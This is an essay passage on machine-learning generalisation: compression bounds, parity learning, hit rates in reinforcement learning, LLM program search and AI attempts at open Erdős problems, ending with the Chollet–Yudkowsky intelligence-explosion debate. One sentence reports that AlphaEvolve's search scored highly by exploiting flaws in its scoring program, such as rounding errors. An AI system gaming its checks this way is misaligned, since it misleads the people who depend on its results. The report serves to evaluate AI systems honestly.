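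If networks generalise because of simplicity, real labels should be more compressible than random ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested this by using trained networks as compressors. Suppose two people have the same images, and one wants to send the other the labels. Listing 50,000 labels from ten equally common classes takes about 166,000 bits. The sender could instead send a compressed network and the extra bits needed to correct its predictions. A label to which the network gives probability p takes about −log2 p extra bits, so confident and correct predictions add very few.

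Using a network to compress labels saves space only if the network can be described in few enough bits. Random labels, like a record of coin tosses, can almost never be compressed, so a network that has memorised them must take up nearly as much space as the labels. Goldblum and colleagues greatly compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, so these labels are almost certainly not random.

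They also give a bound that relates the size of a network's description to its error on new examples. If the description takes K bits and there are n training examples, then with 99% confidence

error on new examples ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln 100) / 2n).

For 50,000 examples and a description of 10,000 bits, the second term is about 0.26, so a network with no training errors gets at most 26% of new examples wrong. For a description of 166,000 bits, the term is above 1, so the bound allows any error rate. The bound therefore separates a network that has found a pattern from one that has memorised its data. It holds only if new examples come from the same source as the training examples and the coding language is fixed in advance.

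The shared preference for simplicity seems to hold across subjects. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into images, then used these to train networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, although neighbouring points in the images had no spatial relationship. Language models also assigned higher probability to simpler number sequences, even before training.

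Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that bounds of this kind can give useful figures, but only when a compressible network happens to fit the data. The bounds can't explain why real data allow this. The researchers suggest that part of the reason may be that people collect, sort and label data in ways that make simple patterns easier to find. This could explain success on curated datasets, but they think it explains less about language taken from the internet, which people curate much less.

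### Why a gradient reveals so little about a parity function

A function can have a very short description and still be nearly impossible to find by following gradients. Parity functions are an example. Each one depends only on whether the number of ones in a chosen subset of the input bits is odd or even. There are 2^d subsets of d input bits, so d bits are enough to specify the function. Parity functions are a tiny and highly structured subset of all functions, so the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out learning them.

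Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, explain why gradient training fails on parity functions. A parity function gives the label 1 if the number of ones in a chosen subset of the input bits is even, and −1 if it is odd. Two input bits have four subsets, counting the empty one, so there are four parity functions.

| Input | No bits chosen | First bit | Second bit | Both bits |
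|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 11 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Any two of these functions agree on half of the inputs and disagree on the other half, so they are uncorrelated. The same is true for any number of bits.

Let p(x) be the network's output on input x and h(x) the correct label, and let the loss be the average of ½(p(x) − h(x))². For one parameter, let g(x) be the rate at which p(x) changes as the parameter increases. The gradient for that parameter is

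average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x).

The first average is the same for every target, so only the second, the correlation between g and the target, can give information about which parity function is correct.

Because the parity functions are uncorrelated with each other, g can't be strongly correlated with many of them. The squares of its correlations with all 2^d parity functions add up to at most the average of g(x)². This works like Pythagoras's theorem, with the parity functions as perpendicular directions. Suppose g is 1 on the input 00 and 0 on the other three. Its correlation with each of the four parity functions is 1/4, so the squares add up to 1/4, which is also the average of g(x)².

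If the target is a random parity function, the average squared signal is therefore at most

(average of g(x)²) / 2^d.

With 30 input bits, the typical signal is at most about 1/32,768 of the typical size of g. The gradient from a random batch of B examples has sampling noise of about 1/√B of the typical size of g, so the batch needs about a billion examples for the noise to be as small as the signal. With 60 bits, the signal is about one part in a billion, which is smaller than the rounding error in many computer calculations. Training then follows almost the same path whichever parity function is correct.

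A deeper or wider network doesn't avoid the problem, because the argument works for any p(x). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues confirmed this with networks large enough to represent every parity function. Accuracy fell as they added input bits, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance in a reasonable time. The difficulty comes from not knowing which bits matter. A designer who knows them in advance can build a network that computes their parity directly.

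### The cost of finding a few relevant bits

We can state the limit more generally using statistical queries. A statistical query returns the average of some quantity over all inputs and their labels, such as how often the first bit is 1 when the label is 1, to within a stated tolerance. A statistical-query algorithm has access only to these averages, not to individual examples. A gradient averaged over many examples is the answer to such a query.

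Suppose the label is the parity of k relevant bits among n. For n = 50, there are 19,600 possible sets of relevant bits when k = 3 and about 10^10 when k = 10.

Suppose each query asks for the average of a quantity between −1 and 1, and the answer can be off by up to 0.1. The algorithm might always get the answer that would be correct if the labels were coin tosses. This answer is close enough unless the query's correlation with the true parity function exceeds 0.1. A query's squared correlations with all the candidate parity functions add up to at most 1, so fewer than 100 of those correlations can exceed 0.1, and each query rules out fewer than 100 candidate sets of bits. In the worst case, finding the right set takes at least about 196 queries for three relevant bits and about 100 million for ten.

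Greater precision reduces the number of queries needed, but each answer then requires more examples. Estimating an average to within 0.1 takes about 100 examples, and to within 0.01 about 10,000. At any precision, the number of queries multiplied by the examples per query must be at least about the number of candidate sets, which is no better than trying every set in turn.

Trying every set is sometimes quick. A computer that checked a billion sets per second would get through all 10^10 in about ten seconds. But with 30 relevant bits among 100, there are about 3 × 10^25 sets, and checking them all would take the same computer around 900 million years.

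### Ways around the limit

An algorithm that can read individual examples can easily find a parity function if every label is correct. It can assign each input bit an unknown that is 1 if the bit is relevant and 0 if not. From each example, it then learns whether the unknowns for the bits that are 1 in that example add up to an odd or even number.

For example, suppose the relevant bits have even parity in 100 and odd parity in 110 and 011. The string 100 shows that the first bit is irrelevant. Given that, 110 shows that the second bit is relevant, and 011 then shows that the third is irrelevant. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the relevant bits in the same way for strings of any length. For 50 bits, 60 random examples suffice more than 99.9% of the time, and the calculation takes a tiny fraction of a second.

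Errors in the labels make this much harder. If 10% of labels are wrong, a batch of 50 examples has only about a 0.5% chance of being entirely correct, so repeating the calculation on a few hundred batches could still succeed. With 500 bits, the chance that 500 examples are all correct is about 10^−23. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the noisy problem, and some cryptographic systems rely on its difficulty.

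Gradient training can also escape the limit in principle. The proof that it fails assumes that each gradient is an average over all inputs, with a tiny error. But SGD can use a batch of one example, whose gradient is (p(x) − h(x))g(x). Anyone who knows the network can calculate p(x) and g(x), and so recover the label h(x) exactly. Averaging over many examples hides this information. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) makes the same objection, noting that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity function from gradients on a list of random inputs.

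*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) suggested that SGD could learn a random parity function in polynomial time with carefully chosen starting parameters. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon later proved that, with suitable starting parameters, SGD can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm. A network set up this way could carry out Gaussian elimination as it trained. But its designer has to build the elimination procedure into the starting parameters, so an ordinary network wouldn't necessarily do the same.

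### How ordinary networks find sparse parities

Ordinary networks can learn parities of a few bits, using roughly as much computation as the statistical-query limit suggests. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Boaz Barak and colleagues trained several common types of network on parities of k out of n bits. The number of training steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. Accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly.

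During the flat period, training already favored the relevant bits, so it was not a random search through sets of bits. Suppose each bit is coded as 1 or −1, so that the parity is the product of the k relevant bits. The gradient for the weight on a bit depends on the average of the parity times that bit times the slope of the unit the weight feeds into. Multiplying the parity by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, while multiplying by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1 bits. The starting network tends to be more strongly correlated with products of fewer bits, so the weights on relevant bits receive slightly larger gradients.

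These small differences add up over many steps before they affect any answers. Barak and colleagues could detect the change in the weights before accuracy improved, so flat accuracy doesn't always mean that training has failed. But the difference between relevant and irrelevant weights shrinks quickly as k grows, so parities of many bits remain out of reach.

### Staircases

Training can find a function of many bits much faster if some of the bits give a signal on their own. Abbe and other colleagues studied functions of this kind, which they called staircases. Using bits coded as 1 or −1, an example is

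x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3.

The first term is correlated with a single bit, so training can find x1 quickly. Once the network uses x1, it needs only one more bit to find x1x2, and then one more to find x1x2x3. The table shows the number of sets of new bits to consider at each step with 50 input bits.

| Target | Sets to consider |
|---|---|
| x1x2x3 | 19,600 |
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | 50 + 49 + 48 = 147 |
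| x1 + x1x2x3x4 | 50 + 18,424 = 18,474 |
| Product of ten bits | about 10^10 |
| Staircase of ten terms, adding one bit each time | 455 |

In the third row, finding x1 barely helps, because the next step still needs three new bits at once. Abbe and colleagues later defined a function's leap as the largest number of new bits needed at any step. They conjectured that training time depends mainly on n raised to the power of the leap, and proved versions of this for certain two-layer networks. Similarly, the widest gap without a reward determined most of the search time for the device with three parts.

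People can also add the missing steps themselves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks groups of k images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and asked whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. Some networks received only the final answer during training, while others also received the direction of each line. The networks that received the directions learned well within 2,500 training steps. The others had 20,000 steps, but fell further behind as k increased, until they made no progress. Labelling the intermediate answers took extra work, and someone had to know which ones would be useful.

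### Finding hidden directions in the data

Researchers also study targets that depend on a few weighted sums of many measurements, because most real inputs are not strings of independent random bits. For instance, a medical outcome might depend on two weighted sums of 1,000 blood measurements. Each set of weights defines a direction in the space of possible inputs. A learner that finds both directions can treat the problem as having two variables instead of 1,000.

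Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, prove that one form of gradient training finds such directions without being given them. They study two-layer networks trained by gradient descent with added random noise, on inputs that follow a bell-shaped distribution. When the noise is low enough, the hidden-layer weights gather around the correct directions, even though the noise tends to spread the weights out.

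If there are M hidden directions, d measurements and N training examples, the prediction error shrinks roughly in proportion to Md/N, apart from logarithmic factors. With two directions and 1,000 measurements, 200,000 examples give an Md/N of 1%. Shang and colleagues show that this rate is close to the best any method can achieve on these problems. The result assumes that the network's units have a suitable form for the target. It describes the weights after training has settled, so it gives the number of examples needed but not the number of training steps.

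## Judging what reinforcement learning and program search can find

Gradient training usually requires the right answer to every training example. For many tasks nobody has those answers, but a computer can check a proposed answer, for instance by running a program on test cases. Reinforcement learning and program search both rely on such checks. A model proposes candidates, the check scores them, and the method makes candidates like the successful ones more likely. Reinforcement learning does this by changing the model's parameters, while program search with a language model usually leaves the parameters alone and changes the prompt. The hit rate, which is the probability that one proposal passes the check, affects what either method can find.

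### Why a success has to turn up first

Developers often train language models on mathematics and code by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and an automatic check gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

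Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts passes, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest problems, from which a model could learn the most, therefore contribute nothing to training. Groups in which every attempt passes also contribute nothing.

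The table shows how often a group contains both a success and a failure.

| Hit rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 5% |

Medium-difficulty problems give a training signal most often. Consistent with this, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training on them gave the best average scores for the same number of attempts.

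*BroRL* (2025) recommends much larger groups and reports that they make training more stable, but larger groups don't raise the hit rate. At a hit rate of 0.1%, 512 attempts produce about 0.5 successes on average, whether they all go to one problem or are split across 64 problems with eight attempts each. At the hit rate of a blind guess at the hidden 20-bit string, only about one in 2,000 groups of 512 attempts would contain a success.

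Penalising failed attempts moves probability away from them but gives no information about which untried answer is right.

### Ways to raise the hit rate

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games. It played against itself, so its opponent was always about as good as it was, and it kept winning about half its games as the play became more difficult.

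Language models don't have this advantage on most tasks. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are vastly more possible texts than moves in Go, so a model that started from scratch would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining on existing text makes sensible answers likely enough for reinforcement learning to begin. But it also makes unusual answers unlikely, which can keep reinforcement learning from exploring them.

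Partial credit can raise the hit rate. Sun and colleagues, for example, gave credit for the share of test cases a program passed. A curriculum can also raise it, by starting with problems the model sometimes solves and moving to harder ones as the model improves. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, and practice on easier problems raises this to once in 20. About one in three groups of eight attempts would then contain a success, up from one in 1,250.

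Composition can help too. If a model gets each of two steps right 30% of the time and always tries them in sequence, it completes both 9% of the time, even without training on the combination. But if it tries the sequence in only one of every 1,000 attempts, its success rate falls to 0.009%.

### Does training add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they made n attempts, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

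1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k).

This is the formula for blind search's chance of success, with attempts in place of candidates.

They tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better when given a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models (the same models before this training) caught up and usually overtook them. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested on 821 others.

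| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The single-attempt score nearly tripled, while the number of problems solved within 256 attempts fell by about 43.

To see how both can happen, suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61% because the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving B in 256 attempts. With 10,000 attempts, it would almost certainly solve B. A fall in pass@256 therefore means that some hit rates have dropped too low to show up reliably in 256 attempts, and the model may still be able to solve those problems.

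The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had not. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, one base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not. Yue and colleagues also found that a base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems.

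Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that the models solved. Among the clear cases, they found at least one sound solution for five of the base model's six problems and four of the trained model's six. Guessing explains some of the successes but not the overall pattern, which also appeared in code, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

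By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model (distillation) scored well above its base model across the range of k. The stronger model's solutions contained methods that the base model would rarely have sampled, so the distilled model didn't need to find them itself. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning methods they tested don't extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. They leave open whether better exploration or longer interaction with an environment could do so.

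### Longer training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues gave a more optimistic answer in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following. The trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. These included a type of planning puzzle that was not in the training problems.

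The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tasks that it already handled well, the share of problems solved within many attempts rose little or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. So the choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement. The starting model was also distilled, so some of the skills it needed may have come from its teacher model.

### Combining skills the model already has

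Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested a model on combinations of functions it couldn't have seen before. They taught a Llama model string-transforming functions with meaningless names, then hid the definitions and rewarded the model for correctly applying one function to the output of another. Afterwards, the model could also handle deeper combinations than those in its training. The skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the next word on the same data produced neither result.

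In other experiments, reinforcement learning found much less. In *OMEGA* (2025), it raised accuracy on separate mathematical skills above 69% in many cases, but the models usually failed when a problem required combining two skills. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a new strategy.

*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests why the results differ. Its problems chain together several calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's performance on problems with three to five calculations when the model had first seen worked examples with two. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, although the model could do each calculation separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' claim. The hit rate at the start would explain the difference if Yuan and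 colleagues' model sometimes applied one function after another without prompting, while the other model almost never chained calculations until it had seen an example.

How well reinforcement learning works also depends on how operations are combined. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalized to longer lists of numbers and to arrangements of operations that were absent from training. They learned expressions that divide the calculation into parts of similar size before they learned deeply nested ones, some of which remained difficult.

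Larger gains don't always mean new abilities. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems that join two questions and tested them on problems that join three. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 69% accuracy per attempt, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a model with 30 billion averaged 78%, compared with 58%. Since the comparison models already solved many of these problems, the new training mainly improved reliability.

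### The newest results on each side

*What Broke & Why* (2026) repeats the finding of Yue and colleagues with a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised the model's single-attempt score by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. These shares match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop could be as small as one problem. The paper needs more evidence to conclude that reinforcement learning "sharpens" and "does not expand".

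*KARL* (2026) argues the opposite for an agent built on the model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of training, the agent did better in two attempts than the original model did in 16. But 16 attempts are too few to show that the original model lacked an ability. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and the base models of Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match the trained ones.

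Cai and colleagues sorted training problems by how many of 256 attempts a model needed to solve them. They then used a stronger model to write worked solutions to ten problems that the first model rarely solved and ten that it hadn't solved at all. They trained the first model on those solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

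Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of the 538 test cases that the base models had failed, 226 became solvable. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed 38 cases that the base models could solve.

Because of the teacher's solutions, the gain can't be attributed entirely to reinforcement learning. The base scores are also surprisingly low. One of the five base models, a distilled DeepSeek model, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt here, although DeepSeek had reported a score of 86%. The test conditions, perhaps a short limit on answers, may have lowered the base models' scores. If so, some of the gain could come from learning to work within those conditions. Ordinary reinforcement learning was also sometimes effective. For Qwen3-8B,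 it raised pass@256 on all three sets of test problems and beat the curriculum on two of them.

Changes inside a model are another kind of evidence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features whose association with reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. The paper interprets these as signs of newly built reasoning behaviour. However, a new feature could help the model do something it could already do, so testing the claim also requires checking which problems became solvable.

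The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model is to solving the task, and most of this evidence fits that conclusion.

### How program search uses a language model

In program search, the candidates are programs and a language model proposes them. A person first writes a scoring program and a simple starting program. The system then repeats four steps:

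1. Choose a few good programs from those found so far and put them in a prompt.
2. Ask the language model to write a new version.
3. Run the new program and score the result.
4. Keep the program if it runs properly and scores well enough, then return to step 1.

The language model was trained on a great deal of code, so its changes are far more likely than random edits to produce a working program. The prompt can also make success more likely as the search proceeds, by giving the model programs that already do well to start from. As in any stepwise search, this helps only if some partial improvements score better than the original.

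FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, applied this method to the cap set problem. The task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, where the grid has 3^8 = 6,561 points, FunSearch found a set of 512, up from the previous record of 496.

FunSearch typically sampled about a million programs, and only four of 140 runs found the set of 512. The researchers had written the part of the program that builds the set, so the search only had to find a rule for which points to try first. The language model can't have copied a set of 512 from its training data, since nobody had published one. But the search's success depended on the researchers choosing a form in which a short rule could describe a good answer.

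AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system from 2025, can change whole programs and usually needs thousands of samples instead of a million. Its developers tried it on more than 50 mathematics problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it on about 20%. For example, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method from 1969 needs. The developers chose the problems, so these percentages don't estimate its success on mathematics in general. A match is also weak evidence of discovery if the known solution could have been in the language model's training data.

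*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, covered 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it for several. The paper also describes failures, and cases where the search got a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, such as rounding errors, without solving the intended problem.

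### How much the evolution adds

AlphaEvolve's developers removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. Results on two kinds of problem got worse when the system always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes. Results also got worse when the prompt had no background information, or when the system used only a small language model.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) makes a broader comparison between elaborate evolutionary systems and simpler methods, including sampling many independent attempts from a language model. The simpler methods matched or beat the evolutionary systems on mathematical problems, the design of AI agents and machine-learning competitions. On the mathematical problems, how a person set up the search space and what knowledge the prompt contained mattered more than the evolutionary procedure.

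It is risky to credit evolutionary search with a result unless someone has tested repeated sampling with the same language model, prompt and budget. If repeated sampling does as well, most of the advantage over blind search comes from the language model and how people stated the problem.

### A search with knowledge written by hand

Knowledge can also come from a designer instead of a trained network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a program search with no neural network. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Hand-written pattern detectors guide AlexNot's evolutionary search for short programs that reproduce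 the examples.

Suppose a rule takes four steps and a designer supplies 50 useful operations. There are 50^4 = 6.25 million four-step programs, and a computer checking a million per second would check them all in about six seconds. If the same rule needed 20 low-level instructions, each chosen from ten kinds, there would be 10^20 programs and the search would take about three million years.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger compare this with the three best entries in a 2025 contest, which scored about the same at over 5,000 times the cost. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the contest puzzles were hidden, while developers can see the public ones. On the contest's current leaderboard, AlexNot combined with last year's winning neural network scored 31.53%, which Case and Danger say is better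 than either alone.

Every puzzle has a different rule, so a designer can't just store the answers. But AlexNot's designers knew that all the rules draw on a few basic ideas, such as movement and counting. AlexNot's low cost shows how much such knowledge can save when it suits the problems. For tasks that use other ideas, someone would have to supply new operations or find a way for the program to learn them.

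### A fixed budget for 68 open problems

Open mathematics problems make novelty easier to judge, because no complete solution exists for a model to have memorised. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped popularise. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered especially interesting and difficult. All were open in August 2026.

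Each AI system got one attempt to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. Four other models solved none. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, each solution costs about $10,000, including failed attempts.

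In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report further attempts with the same model, many with larger budgets. The table includes the original run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

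All these attempts cost over $220,000. Spending about eleven times the original amount raised the number of solved problems from two to five. The hit rate varied greatly, even though one expert had judged all the problems difficult. The other problems may still have been within reach despite the 172 failures, because each problem got only two to five attempts. A problem with a 20% hit rate would remain unsolved after three attempts about half the time.

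The test did not control the budget perfectly. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the test measured its spending at a cheaper model's prices, and failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded the first disproof of problem 1. But Astra was shown the wrong remaining budget as it worked, and might have paced its work differently with the right one.

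The requirement to use Lean may also hide some mathematical successes, because a system could find a correct argument but run out of money before it finished writing the argument in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved an earlier Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

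The accepted proofs are new in the sense that nobody had proved or disproved these statements before. For problem 126, Astra found three distinct arguments, which gave results of different strength. It's less clear how new the proofs' ideas are, since a proof can combine known methods in a way that people had overlooked. Adamczewski and Bloom expect that mathematicians will need time to judge this.

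By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released. Failure within a $300 budget in September was therefore a poor guide to what other systems or larger efforts could do within weeks. The later solutions weren't produced under the fixed-budget rules, so they can't be added to Astra's score.

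### Successes without a count of failures

Most announcements of AI mathematics omit the number of failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a hit rate. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 in total, or $200 each. That estimate covers only the problems Astra solved, while the $10,000 per solution in the Erdős test includes spending on problems that remained unsolved.

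A result can also look new because earlier publications were overlooked. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom explained at the time that GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions, and that his website had listed the problems as open only because he hadn't known about those papers.

First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, addresses both concerns by fixing its problems in advance and choosing ones that their authors have solved but whose solutions are unpublished. In October 2026 it gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten such problems, each with a solution of at most 12 pages. Astra solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra more extensively, solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times as much. These success rates are much higher than in the Erdős test, but every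 problem had a short solution that a person had already found. Reviewers judged that only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately, which makes it harder to tell how much of each argument was new.

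## Testing arguments from no free lunch to the limits of AI

Some people think the no-free-lunch theorem limits every AI system, whatever its budget. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued this way in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until AI far exceeds human ability.

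### Chollet's argument

MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the essay passage by passage and answers it. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, and the reply is by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The part of Chollet's argument that uses the theorem goes roughly like this:

1. No problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems.
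2. Intelligence is a problem-solving method.
3. So no intelligence is general, and each is intelligent only about particular kinds of problem.
4. If a mind is tied to a particular body, environment and kind of problem, changing its brain alone can't make it arbitrarily more intelligent.
5. So an AI can't set off an explosion by improving its own design.

The theorem supports only step 1, where "all possible problems" means that every function gets equal weight. Step 3 follows if "general" means better than chance when averaged over all functions in this way. But an intelligence explosion needs only an AI that is good at designing AI and at whatever else that work requires, which is a far smaller set than all possible problems.

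Without the theorem, steps 3 and 4 rest on Chollet's other evidence. He points out that the intelligent systems we know are specialised, and that children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities. This may show that intelligence depends on its surroundings, but it doesn't show how capable a better brain could become in the same surroundings.

We can also test the argument by applying it to people. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* points out that the human brain is a physical system, so any theorem that ruled out machine intelligence in general would also rule out human intelligence. Yudkowsky similarly asks why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't have shown that humans could never do much more than chimpanzees.

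### Predicting coin flips

Yudkowsky's main reply is that some methods are more general than others even though none is best on every problem. He compares four ways of predicting a sequence of coin flips. The first always gives heads a probability of 73%. The second is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts with no opinion about the coin. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

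(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, for example, it gives heads a probability of 5/6. The third predictor is a person, who would also notice if heads and tails alternated. The fourth is Solomonoff's predictor, which can learn any pattern that a short program can produce.

We can calculate how much generality increases the loss, which is again −log2 of the probability given to what actually happened. A person's predictions are hard to calculate, so the last column uses a simple substitute that puts 1% of its starting weight on the rule "heads and tails alternate, starting with heads" and 99% on Laplace's rule.

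| Sequence of 1,000 flips | Always 50% | Always 73% heads | Laplace's rule | Laplace's rule plus alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 730 heads, no pattern | 1,000 bits | 841 bits | 846 bits | 846 bits |
| 70 heads, no pattern | 1,000 bits | 1,789 bits | 372 bits | 372 bits |
| Heads and tails alternate | 1,000 bits | 1,172 bits | 1,005 bits | 7 bits |
| 500 heads, no pattern | 1,000 bits | 1,172 bits | 1,005 bits | 1,005 bits |

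Assuming in advance that the coin lands heads 73% of the time lowers the loss by only five bits compared with Laplace's rule when the assumption is right, and makes it much higher when the coin is different. Laplace's rule only counts heads and tails, so it does equally badly on the last two sequences. The small weight on alternation fixes this and adds only about 0.01 bits to the loss on the other sequences.

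The no-free-lunch theorem still holds for these predictors. Averaged over all 2^1,000 sequences, none can have a loss below 1,000 bits. But Laplace's rule exceeds that minimum by only about four bits on average, or 0.4%. Its large gains on sequences with far more heads than tails, or the reverse, require only a tiny extra loss on nearly all the others.

Yudkowsky's ranking depends on the world having patterns that these predictors can detect. He says that we live in a "low-entropy", or orderly, universe, where a million heads in a row make another head more likely. This answers Chollet, because the theorem gives no reason to think that the universe is disorderly. But order alone doesn't show that a given method will do well. Wolpert stresses that, loosely speaking, as many priors favour one method as favour its rival, so we also need some reason to think that the order in our universe suits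 the method. Chollet needs a similar assumption, since he also draws conclusions about future AI from the intelligent systems people have seen so far.

### How much experience a general method needs

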